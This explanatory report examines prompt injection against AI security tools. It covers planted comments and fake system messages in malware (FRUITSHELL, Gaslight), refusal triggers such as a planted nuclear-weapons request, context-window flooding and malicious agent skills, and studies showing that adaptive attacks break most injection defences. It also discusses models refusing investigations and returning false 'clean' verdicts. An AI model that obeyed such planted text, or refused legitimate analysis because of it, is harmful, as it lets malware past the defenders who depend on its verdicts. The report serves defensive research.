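The lookup probably worked better in the test than it would in a product, because Koide and colleagues filled the database with the brands in their own test pages. A product would need a much larger database that is kept up to date. Also, some phishing pages, such as those that offer free gift cards, don't imitate any brand.

An attacker can also try to make the detector look up the wrong brand. InjectDefuser takes the brand name from the page's title and description, both of which the attacker writes. The attack is especially dangerous when the phishing page is on a platform where anyone can publish, such as Google Sites. If planted text makes the detector identify Google as the imitated brand, the domain check finds a genuine Google domain and clears the page.

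Chen, Kafai and colleagues tested this attack on 500 links. It cut the detection rate from 80% to 52% for a simpler detector that identifies the brand from a screenshot and then checks the domain, but only from 90% to 88% for MemoPhishAgent. The researchers attribute the difference to MemoPhishAgent's use of several kinds of evidence, including its past verdicts on similar pages. MemoPhishAgent's overall accuracy fell more, from 96% to 86%. The two-point fall in detection rate is too small to explain that drop, so MemoPhishAgent must also have wrongly flagged more harmless pages.

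A product could list public hosting platforms separately in its database, because a genuine Google domain doesn't show that Google wrote the page.

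## What happens when malware addresses the AI that inspects it?

Most of the time, the model still recognises the malware. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports tests by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, in which the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. There appears to be no confirmed case in which text addressed to the model got malware past a customer's security product. Several attackers now try to make the model give no answer instead of a false one. Whether that helps them depends on what the product does when an answer is missing.

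### From a prototype to working malware

A product that inspects files with a language model often extracts the readable text first, then sends it to the model with the analyst's question. This text is the code and comments in a script, or the strings (runs of readable characters) in a compiled program. Malware authors have long scrambled their code to make it hard to read, and some now also add sentences addressed to the model. They can easily add these to a script as comments, which don't affect how the malware runs.

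Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) was the first public report of malware addressing the AI that inspects it. It described a sample containing a plain override instruction, which failed against some models. The sample looked like a separate component or an experiment, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the instruction. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, the company's own AI analysis system flagged the file as malicious and identified an attempted prompt injection in it.

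A malware family called FRUITSHELL is probably older than that prototype, since Fetterman calls it the first of its kind and Talos's samples go back to January 2025. It is a reverse shell, a program that connects a victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands. The script begins with a two-line comment telling AI models that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so. According to Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack*, Google's threat-intelligence group listed FRUITSHELL among five types of malware with new AI features.

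Over the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts. At least four actors were responsible for these scripts, and none was a variant of FRUITSHELL. They ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

By June 2026, text of this kind had also appeared in supply-chain attacks, in which criminals put malicious code into packages that programmers download and build on. ESET's *GuardBreaker* summarises two findings about the Hades campaign, which used PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The security company Socket found fake system instructions and text on forbidden topics placed before the malicious code. StepSecurity, another security company, found an instruction to ignore that code and report the package as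 clean.

The main file of one package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, repeated a short sentence tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began. This was apparently meant to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, rather than to persuade the model.

Also in June, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a backdoor for Macs that it attributes with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The malware can steal browser data, command histories and the file where macOS keeps saved passwords. It also contains 3.5 kilobytes of fake system messages, 38 in all, about expired credentials, full disks, exhausted memory and repeated failures. Some warn of injection problems in the analysis itself.

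The messages copy the markers that an analysis program might put around data before passing it to a model. An AI agent that treats them as genuine may conclude that its session has broken down and stop working. This is plausible because the messages are a form of forged structure, which worked well against GPT-4o mini's log summaries. SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and does not report testing the messages on a model.

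ESET found a simpler method in September 2026. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that downloads MATCHBOIL, which the group uses to install further malware. A comment in the script asked for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. This is a refusal trigger, text planted to make a model decline to analyse the material around it. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and thinks the group wanted an AI scanner to stop before it reached the malicious code.

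The cases fall into four groups by aim.

| Aim | Examples | What the attacker hopes the model will do |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the file harmless | Check Point's prototype, FRUITSHELL, one Hades prompt | Return a clean verdict |
| Trigger a refusal | GuardBreaker, other Hades text | Decline to answer |
| Fake a technical failure | Gaslight | Give up or cut the analysis short |
| Fill the context window | The npm package | Never reach the malicious code |

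SentinelLABS mentions another refusal trigger in the leaked code of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm. The trigger was a string intended to stop Claude Code from analysing the file.

### Talos's 84 samples

Talos's collection, the largest so far, contains 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026 in four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The researchers found them with a toolkit called CAIRN. According to *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), the toolkit searches existing records about files without downloading or running them. These records include extracted strings, antivirus labels and notes on how a file behaved in a sandbox (an isolated computer for running suspicious programs).

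CAIRN has up to 24 search filters, each for a different trace of AI, such as the web addresses of AI providers or text addressed to an AI analyst. Rules then sort the results into three tiers. The first requires only some trace of AI, the second requires a combination of traces that suggests the malware really uses or targets AI, and the third requires a match to a named malware family.

The techniques range in sophistication from simple comments like FRUITSHELL's to what Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, calls "template spraying", which is designed to trick specific language models. The deception is usually secondary to the main threat. MANTLEMAZE, for instance, also exploits flawed drivers to switch off a computer's security software from inside the operating system's kernel.

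Fetterman and Cadieux describe the main result differently. Fetterman says the best techniques steered the outcome in about 35% of test runs, while Cadieux, in a summary published the same day, gives 35% for the techniques in general. Fetterman wrote up the research, so the figure probably applies to the best techniques, and the average would then be lower.

The 35% is not a reliable estimate for any particular product. Cadieux doesn't name the models behind it, and the choice of model can greatly change the result, as it did in Shah's test with cloud logs.

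A rate per run also leaves open how much a second opinion would help. Suppose that a text succeeds in 35% of runs and that each run is independent of the others. If a product analyses the file three times and accepts a clean verdict only when all three runs agree, the attacker succeeds in

$$0.35^3 \approx 4.3\%$$

of cases. But suppose instead that the text always fools one model and never fools the others, and that 35% is the average across them. Asking the same model three times would then achieve nothing, while asking a different model might solve the problem. A product team can find out which is closer to the truth by running each sample several times on each model it uses.

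### Is the text always detectable?

Fetterman argues that text aimed at an AI analyst can always be detected because it must be plaintext, meaning unencrypted and readable. Cadieux therefore advises security teams to treat commands inside a program as suspicious if they are addressed to analysis systems.

A model can only follow an instruction it can read, so the text has to be readable when it reaches the model, though not necessarily in the original file. Gaslight stores its password-stealing script in base64, a common way of encoding data, and an AI agent that decodes the script will then read whatever is in it. A search of the original file alone could miss an instruction encoded this way, so the product has to repeat the search after each decoding step, on the text that the model is about to receive.

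The second half is weaker, because software can read a text without recognising it as an attack. Someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal on 22 May, and a month later none of the service's static engines, which examine a file without running it, had flagged it. Apple's protection detected the file, but only by its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the attacker alters a single byte. The static engines may not have been checking for fake system messages, so Gaslight shows that readable text can go unnoticed, but not that a search designed to find it would have missed it.

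A purpose-built search also has to handle innocent-looking wording. Check Point Research has separately shown that an instruction written in plain prose can get past a language model that screens prompts, but it does not claim that this wording makes the target model more likely to obey.

Talos's collection cannot answer the question, because CAIRN finds samples partly by searching for text that openly addresses an AI and may have missed malware with subtler text. Khodayari and colleagues' count of injections on web pages had the same limitation.

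The phrase "always detectable" also leaves out false alarms. Security companies put attackers' phrases into their own scanners and test files, and ordinary AI software contains many instructions to models. A command addressed to a malware analyst is rarer, and an honest programmer has little reason to write one. Such a command is a good warning sign, but a product that blocked every file containing one would probably also block some security tools.

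A more defensible version of Talos's claim is that the product always has a chance to inspect the text, because the product itself passes the text to the model. Attackers can scramble ordinary malicious code so that a scanner can't tell what it does until the program runs, but a message meant to persuade a model has to be readable by that model, and the product can keep a copy.

### Skills, where every file gives an AI instructions

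Looking for instructions to an AI is nearly useless for detecting malicious agent skills, because all skills are meant to instruct an AI. A skill is a package of instructions and code that helps an AI agent do tasks such as analysing data or administering a computer. People share skills on sites like ClawHub, which serves users of the OpenClaw assistant.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported in February that VirusTotal had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. They posed as helpful automation but delivered backdoors, password stealers and other malware. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) extended the work to 35,878 skills, a figure that counts every skill analysed, whether or not it was malicious or hid anything.

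Another survey separates those categories more clearly. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills. It also counted at least eight manually confirmed malicious skills that were still available on ClawHub. A critical issue can result from carelessness, so the 13.4% shouldn't be read as the share of skills that attack their users.

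Unlike a scanner for ordinary programs, a scanner for skills has to compare what the skill does with what its description promises. An instruction to read a file and send the result somewhere could be what the user wants from a backup skill, but theft in a skill for formatting spreadsheets. The scanner should also compare the text a human reviewer sees with the text the agent will read, as some email filters do, because a difference between them is hard to explain innocently in a package that users are expected to trust.

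### Intent and success

Nearly all the evidence from real malware concerns what attackers are trying to do. Fetterman reasons that operators who plant such text believe that AI will inspect their files. This seems right for UAC-0099, which evidently thinks about what defenders run, because its malware also checks for IDA and Wireshark, two tools that analysts use. The inference is weaker for the nine scripts that contain a copy of FRUITSHELL's comment, because someone might copy two lines in a few seconds without knowing whether they work or whether any AI will read the file.

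To show that planted text caused a product to miss malware, an investigator would need the product's verdict on the file and a second run with the text removed. If the file still passes, something else caused the miss. Gaslight shows why the second run matters. VirusTotal's static engines failed to flag it, but its fake system messages can't have been the cause, because engines that only match patterns don't follow instructions in text.

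None of the malware cases seems to come with that kind of comparison for a customer's product. The closest evidence is the Talos test, which shows that some of the techniques can work on some models, and Koide and colleagues' finding that text on a fake login page can provoke a refusal. Researchers have bypassed working scanners, though. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports several ways around Cisco's skill scanner, and Trail of Bits then submitted changes to strengthen it. A scanner can fail for reasons unrelated to prompt injection, so this is stronger evidence that the products are fallible than that attackers can use prompt injection to cause a wrong verdict.

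The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because malware scanners, like email filters, seldom leave a record of what they missed.

### A missing answer is not a clean verdict

A product might block a file only if the model answers "malicious". GuardBreaker would defeat that product if the model refused to answer, even if the model hadn't misjudged the script. The file would also get through if the model timed out, gave an unreadable answer or stopped its analysis halfway.

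The product therefore needs a third outcome, "no verdict", that never leads to release by itself. A model's clean verdict should count only under these conditions:

1. The model received every part of the file that can affect what it does, including decoded layers.
2. It finished the analysis and returned an answer in the required format.
3. The answer explicitly classifies the file, and doesn't merely leave out any mention of danger.

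The first condition deals with the npm package. At around five tokens per sentence, 20,000 repetitions would be about 100,000 tokens. Some current models can take in more than that, but a product may set a lower limit to save money and silently cut off the rest of the file. The product should record how much of the file the model read. Ordinary software can also find long repetition easily, because it compresses to almost nothing.

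Treating every refusal as proof of malware would be a mistake in the other direction. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 42% of attacked HTML pages and 18% of clean ones. If one page in a hundred contained an attack, only about 2% of its refusals would concern attacked pages:

$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.01}{0.42 \times 0.01 + 0.18 \times 0.99} \approx 2.3\%$$

Those rates are for web pages, and the rates for malware may be quite different. But if a refusal is about twice as likely for an attack as for a harmless file, it is a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove the file is malicious.

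The product can look more closely without immediately calling an analyst. It can hold the file and run it in a sandbox, where a comment about nuclear weapons doesn't affect what the script does. McBroom (2026) similarly argues in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that behavioural detection can stop AI-written malware however the code was produced. The product can also send the file to a second model, preferably from another developer, since a trigger made for one company's model may not work on another's.

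For scripts, the product can try again with the comments removed. GuardBreaker's request and FRUITSHELL's claim about prime numbers were both in comments, so this would remove them without changing the program. It wouldn't help with Gaslight, whose messages are strings inside a compiled file. Deleting suspicious text also destroys evidence, as the keyword scrubber did with logs, so the product should keep the original text and tell whoever reviews the file what it removed.

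A person should decide the remaining cases, although ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human review, simply to cause delays. The delay mostly wastes the defender's time if the product keeps the file in quarantine during the review, but it also gives the attacker time if the product has already delivered the file and is only investigating an alert. How the product handles a missing answer should therefore depend on whether the malware could already be running.

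### The dispute over safety filters

Cisco Talos blames part of the problem on AI providers. In an August 2026 newsletter, it argued that the providers' safety filters can slow or halt an investigation, and that attackers may benefit whether or not they caused the refusal. Talos agrees that refusals should go to a person but points out that this takes time. It doesn't object to safety filters as such, but it wants security teams to set their own limits in the software that runs their agents and to be able to lift specific safeguards temporarily with authorisation.

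Talos's own comparison of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings gives the complaint some support, because more reasoning sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers. The refusals are real, although Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products and has a commercial interest in more permissive models.

Providers also have a reasonable concern, because an analyst and a criminal who wants to copy a piece of malware may ask in identical words how it disables security software. Attackers already use AI tools. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Talos collected from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. If a provider removed its restrictions for anyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers would claim that too.

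One compromise is vetted access, where the provider checks who customers are and what work they do, then relaxes some restrictions for them. This suits a large security company better than a small team that needs help during an attack and hasn't applied yet. The provider must also watch for stolen accounts, because an approved account would be valuable to a criminal.

Vetted access for security work wouldn't necessarily stop GuardBreaker, however. The planted comment concerned nuclear weapons, and no provider has a reason to lift its restrictions on those for a malware analyst, who doesn't want an answer to the request anyway. The model refuses because it mistakes the planted request for the analyst's. It should instead treat the request as part of the evidence.

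A filter that scans everything sent to the model may block the whole job because of the planted comment, but one that checks only the model's answer would have nothing to block, since a malware verdict contains no instructions for building a weapon. Moving the filter wouldn't help if the model has learned to decline whenever such a request appears in its input. Changing that would take further training, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do without the provider.

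## Do injection defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Most injection defences fail when the attacker adapts. Researchers who revised their attacks to get past a particular defence have broken nearly every one they tried, including several that had stopped almost all of a fixed set of attacks. In one 2025 study, revised attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested. In another, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve tested. A simple check on the model's output held through 15,000 attacks in 2026, but it protected a short list of known secrets, which is much easier than protecting a security product's verdict.

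### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

A test with static attacks measures how well a defence stops injections written earlier, often against older models. The developer may even have trained the defence on similar texts. A real attacker can start with an injection that the defence stops and change the wording until it works. Defenders therefore need to know the success rate of the best attack someone can find, which can be far higher than the average over an old list of attacks.

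Persistence helps the attacker even without any skill. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same text to the same model again may just produce the same failure, in which case the formula overstates the risk. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed much more often than the formula predicts. In the *BrowseSafe++* experiment with a detector in place, the original injections succeeded 1.4% of the time. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have an 11% chance of at least one success, but a series of eight revised attempts succeeded 60% of the time.

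A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. This applies to the system cards that AI developers publish with new models as much as to academic papers. The same model could have a success rate of 1% per attempt and 63% within 100 attempts.

### The defences that fell in 2025

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents that read outside material and use tools. Three were detectors, four changed the model's input (such as by adding a warning or repeating the user's request), and one gave the model extra training. The attacker had full access to the model, the detectors and the prompts, and used software to optimise each attack against the defence it faced.

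Optimised attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defences. ProtectAI's detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and 10% on one built on Llama 3 8B. Both models are small and old, and the test had only 100 cases. The original injections worked only 9% of the time on the Llama agent with no defence, so the optimised attacks overcame the model's own resistance as well as the added protection. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone and expect some combinations to be stronger.

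In a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve defences. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The table shows results for some of the others.

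| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| ProtectAI's detector, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
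| MELON | Repeats the job without the user's request and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Static attacks from the same benchmark had succeeded at rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel, a trained version of known-answer detection, failed in every case.

Many of the injections that got past the filters were not obviously harmful. One reads like a routine office note about company policy. A filter strict enough to catch such texts would also flag a lot of legitimate mail. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem, but Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

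The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. The participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% of them. A scenario counted as broken by the participants if any one of them succeeded.

These rates don't predict how often criminals would get through. The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, not how much effort breaking it would take. When they attacked the filters, they also saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt.

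### Smaller gaps and a few exceptions in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences, most of them from the list above. For each defence, it took the most successful attack of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

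However, the two figures come from different sets of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40, a "vulnerable subset" chosen separately for each model because the full set would have cost too much. If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, some of the 20-point rise is due to the choice of cases, not adaptation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was 11.5 points.

He and colleagues also built a defence, RETA, which trains the model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's request, instead of judging whether a text looks like an injection. They tested it against six kinds of adaptive attack, with 40 cases of each. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 240 cases (2.9%) on one model and 9 of 240 (3.75%) on the other. This is a good result, and better tested than a near-zero score on static attacks, though the people who built the defence also chose the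 attacks.

RETA's approach would probably help an email assistant more than an email filter. Sending money to a stranger doesn't follow from "summarise my inbox". But if the operator has asked whether an email is dangerous, "benign" is a relevant answer, and the model can give it wrongly without doing anything outside its task.

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising reports, again mainly with Qwen3-4B. Its adaptive attack used a second copy of this small model to rewrite each injection, based on whether the defence had blocked it or the target model had ignored it. The static attack in the table combines several well-known tricks.

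| Defence | Score on normal tasks, no attack | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |

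PISanitizer looks best in the first two columns of results but is one of the worst in the last. SecAlign++, which retrains the model, held up much better but made the model noticeably worse at its normal work. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but at its default settings it also rejected most clean text. It had ranked injections perfectly in the *BASIS* test, but someone still has to choose the score at which the detector blocks a text, and a cut-off that suits one kind of text can be useless for another.

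The team also tested larger models on a question-answering task, using a single undisguised injection per case. The injection succeeded 83% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 70% on GPT-5 and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It counted as successful if the answer included what the attacker wanted, such as a phishing link or a false error message. Those models date from 2025, but repeated attempts also succeeded against newer ones in *BrowseSafe++*.

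In another *PIArena* test, which is closer to what a security product does, Geng and colleagues planted false information that would lead the model to a wrong answer. The attack worked 81% of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard, 67% with PISanitizer and 58% with SecAlign++. Filters that look for instructions are poorly suited to this attack, as they are to false statements planted in logs, because the planted text often contains no instructions.

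### The check that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. An attacking program then tried to get the chatbot to reveal them, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. The program and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. This was direct injection, since the attacker was the chatbot's user.

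Five defences that relied on the model or on screening the attacker's messages all eventually failed badly. Input screening, which combined phrase rules with a language-model classifier, lasted 39 rounds. The longest-lasting defence, which put security rules at the start and end of the prompt, failed after 277 rounds, or about 2,770 attempts. In its first 25 rounds it had leaked only a fragment of its instructions, so a test of 250 attempts would have made it look nearly perfect.

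The sixth defence was a few lines of ordinary code that compared each reply with the chatbot's instructions and blocked any reply containing a match. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, with this check either alone or combined with the other defences. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000; three runs of one configuration would make 15,000.)

The test was almost certain to produce this result because the scoring program, like the check, looked for exact matches. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret would have passed the check and been scored as no leak, a weakness Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The score of zero leaks shows that the check reliably blocked exact copies, but some information may still have got out. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

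The check has an advantage in that an attacker's instructions cannot change how a string comparison works. A security product could use one to stop its assistant from repeating a stored password. But someone must specify in advance what must never appear in the output, and nobody can do that for a verdict. "Benign" is the correct answer for most email, and the text is identical when the answer is wrong. Blocking only the wrong answers would require knowing which emails are harmless, which is what the operator wanted the model to find out.

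Summaries are even harder to check. The forged end-of-log marker in Pandey and Bhujang's test worked mostly by making the model omit the attack or play it down, and a search for forbidden text can't detect an omission. Ordinary code can help when it has an independent fact to compare against, such as a bank's genuine domain, but it protects only the part of the verdict that depends on that fact.

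### What a real attacker gets to see

The five studies gave their attackers very different amounts of information.

| Test | What the attacker could see | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | The model's internals, the detectors and the prompts | Vicuna-7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Nasr and colleagues | Anything from final outputs to the model's internals, depending on the defence | Several, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
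| He and colleagues | The design of the defence and the agent's behaviour | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Geng and colleagues | The model's response and signs of whether the defence had reacted | Mainly Qwen3-4B |
| Deep and colleagues | The chatbot's replies | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Someone who sends a phishing email to a company gets almost none of this feedback. The sender may never learn whether a filter stopped the message, a model ignored the injection or the recipient was away. An attacker who plants text in a log gets even less. This is a good reason to expect lower success rates in practice than in these tests, and for a product not to tell senders why it rejected their mail.

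Attackers can practise on a defence before a real attack, though. Anyone can download ProtectAI's detector and Prompt Guard, and a criminal could buy or steal access to a commercial product. Zhan and colleagues found that an attack optimised against one defence was usually most effective against that defence and weaker against others, so an attacker who guesses wrong about the product loses some of the benefit of practising. But an attacker's ignorance of the defence is only partial protection, as MELON's 76% shows.

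### Can anyone fix the underlying flaw?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OWASP's Ariel Fogel both say language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because nothing inside them reliably separates instructions from data. On this view, better training makes a model harder to fool but not immune, so it is unsurprising when an adaptive attack defeats a defence.

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that some prompt will always get past any fixed set of guardrails, but the proven result is narrower than the announcement suggests. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, was published in May in *IEEE Security & Privacy* as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026). His 2025 preprint of the same title gives the full argument.

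It adapts a 1974 theorem by Gregory Chaitin, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Chaitin's theorem concerns the shortest computer program that prints a given string. Some strings have no short program because they contain no pattern. As the security company Pentera explains, every fixed and consistent system of rules has a limit. When $n$ is above that limit, the system can't prove for any string that its shortest program is longer than $n$ bits, even though this is true of infinitely many strings.

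Suppose a checker could prove, for a very large $n$, that a particular string has no program shorter than $n$ bits. Then someone could write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds this one, and prints the string. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down (20 bits for a million). For a large enough $n$, this program is much shorter than $n$ bits, which contradicts what the checker proved.

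In a preprint, Vassilev applies the theorem to prompts that a policy blocks. The result is that no checker can prove every true statement about the length of programs that print blocked prompts. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion doesn't follow. A guardrail can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that prints it. For example, a chatbot that refuses every prompt blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, but nothing gets past it. Such a chatbot is useless, and perhaps every useful system can be evaded, but proving this would require an assumption about which prompts a useful system has to accept. The proof makes no such assumption.

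The preprint also has a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. This version splits into two cases. In one of them, the statement about program length is false, so a checker should not be able to prove it.

NIST's practical conclusion that no fixed set of guardrails will hold forever may well be right, but the experiments support it better than the proof does. The proof doesn't show how to find a prompt that works, or estimate how often one would work or how much effort it would take to find. The theorem by Pant and colleagues on trusted and untrusted text is closer to prompt injection.

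### Is expensive good enough?

Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. This advice doesn't depend on the proof. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. On this view, a defence can be worthwhile even if everyone knows it will eventually fail.

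Some evidence suggests that attacks can be made harder. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the output check, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where revealing all three secrets scores 0.9. With any one of those defences alone, the worst leak scored at least 0.9. The choice of model may matter too. With no added defence, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model also acted as its own attacker, so Claude may have seemed more resistant partly because it was a less effective attacker.

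Still, 300 rounds is only 3,000 messages. The longest-lasting single defence in that study broke after 2,770 attempts, which would have cost $277 at ten cents each, while the average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost the victim about $123,000. The comparison is crude, since a leaked token isn't a bank transfer and an email sender doesn't get an informative reply to every attempt. But the price of the attempts is unlikely to deter anyone, so the lack of feedback probably protects an email filter more than the number of attempts needed does.

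An injection that works against a widely used product may also work against every customer until the vendor responds, so the attacker's effort per victim falls as the product gains customers. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware doesn't provide the kind of security that cryptography does, where breaking a code would take more computing than anyone has. Antivirus software is a better comparison for a security product. It has always missed some new malware, and its value depends heavily on how quickly the vendor notices a miss and updates every customer.

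## Can a filter recognise phishing written by AI, and does authorship matter?

Filters can catch much of the phishing that AI writes, but knowing that AI wrote a message helps very little, because honest people also use AI to write email. Filters that judge only the wording are the easiest to defeat. On a 2025 collection of phishing and harmless emails, all written by AI, older text classifiers did barely better than a filter that flags everything, while most of the language models tested did much better. Authorship also made little difference to people in a 2026 trial with 7,741 university staff. About 4% clicked on a generic phishing email whether AI or a person had written it, while about 10% clicked on personalised emails written by AI.

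### Two separate questions

Whether AI wrote an email is a separate question from whether the email is malicious. People write scams too, and AI assistants are used for legitimate emails, such as polite reminders about unpaid invoices.

Some methods for recognising AI-written text look for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer builds into the model's choice of words. A criminal who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. Other methods measure how predictable each word would be to a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 44 studies of AI-written phishing, concludes that these general methods do not fully meet the needs of phishing detection.

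Even a perfect authorship detector would be of little use to a filter. Suppose that 1 email in 1,000 is phishing, and that AI helped to write 60% of phishing and 40% of honest mail. The chance that an AI-written email is phishing is then

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.001}{0.6 \times 0.001 + 0.4 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0015$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 emails is phishing, and AI writes 60% of the phishing and 40% of the honest mail. Knowing that AI wrote an email then raises the probability that it is phishing from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000. A filter that blocked all AI-written mail would block 40% of the honest mail and still let through 40% of the phishing. These shares are invented, and estimates of how much malicious mail AI writes vary widely, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If AI wrote every phishing email and the honest share stayed the same, the probability would still be only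 about 2.5 in 1,000. A real detector would also make mistakes, which would weaken the evidence further.

Useful signals are rare in legitimate email. Suppose that 30% of phishing emails, but only 0.1% of legitimate ones, link to a newly registered domain that imitates a known company. Such a link would raise the probability that an email is phishing from 1 in 1,000 to about 230 in 1,000.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites an earlier detector that identified 98.96% of AI-generated phishing emails. If people wrote all the harmless emails in such a test, a detector can score well just by recognising AI's style, and it will then flag legitimate emails written with an AI assistant. The test is much more informative if AI wrote both the phishing and the harmless emails.

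Authorship does matter for other purposes, since it can help investigators connect messages from one campaign or estimate how criminals' methods are changing. AI removes the spelling mistakes that used to reveal many scams, so filters and people that relied on those mistakes need other evidence.

### What filters use instead

Most email filters combine the wording with four other kinds of evidence.

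The first is **sender authentication**, which relies on three standards. SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the owner ask receiving servers to reject mail that fails. Together they make it hard to forge the exact address of a company that enforces them. They don't stop a criminal who registers a similar-looking domain or breaks into a real account.

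A filter can also use the **history** between sender and recipient, such as whether they have corresponded before and whether replies would now go to a different address. It can check **links and hosting**, including a domain's age and where a link finally leads. It can also take the **request** into account, since an email that asks for a password or announces a new bank account deserves more scrutiny than one that asks for a meeting.

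Suppose a company receives an email, apparently from a supplier's finance manager, asking it to pay the next invoice into a new account. The table compares two ways a criminal could send that email.

| Evidence | From a similar-looking domain | From the supplier's own mailbox, after a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Passes, but for the wrong domain | Passes |
| History | No earlier mail from this address | Years of normal correspondence |
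| Links and hosting | Newly registered sending domain | Nothing unusual if there is no link |
| Request | New bank account | New bank account |

In the first case, the filter has plenty of evidence, however well AI has written the message. In the second, the request is almost the only warning sign. Better wording can make the request sound routine, but the criminal still has to make it at some point. Suppliers do change banks, so the filter can't block every such email. It can warn the recipient, who can call the supplier on a number already on file.

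### A campaign with AI-made code

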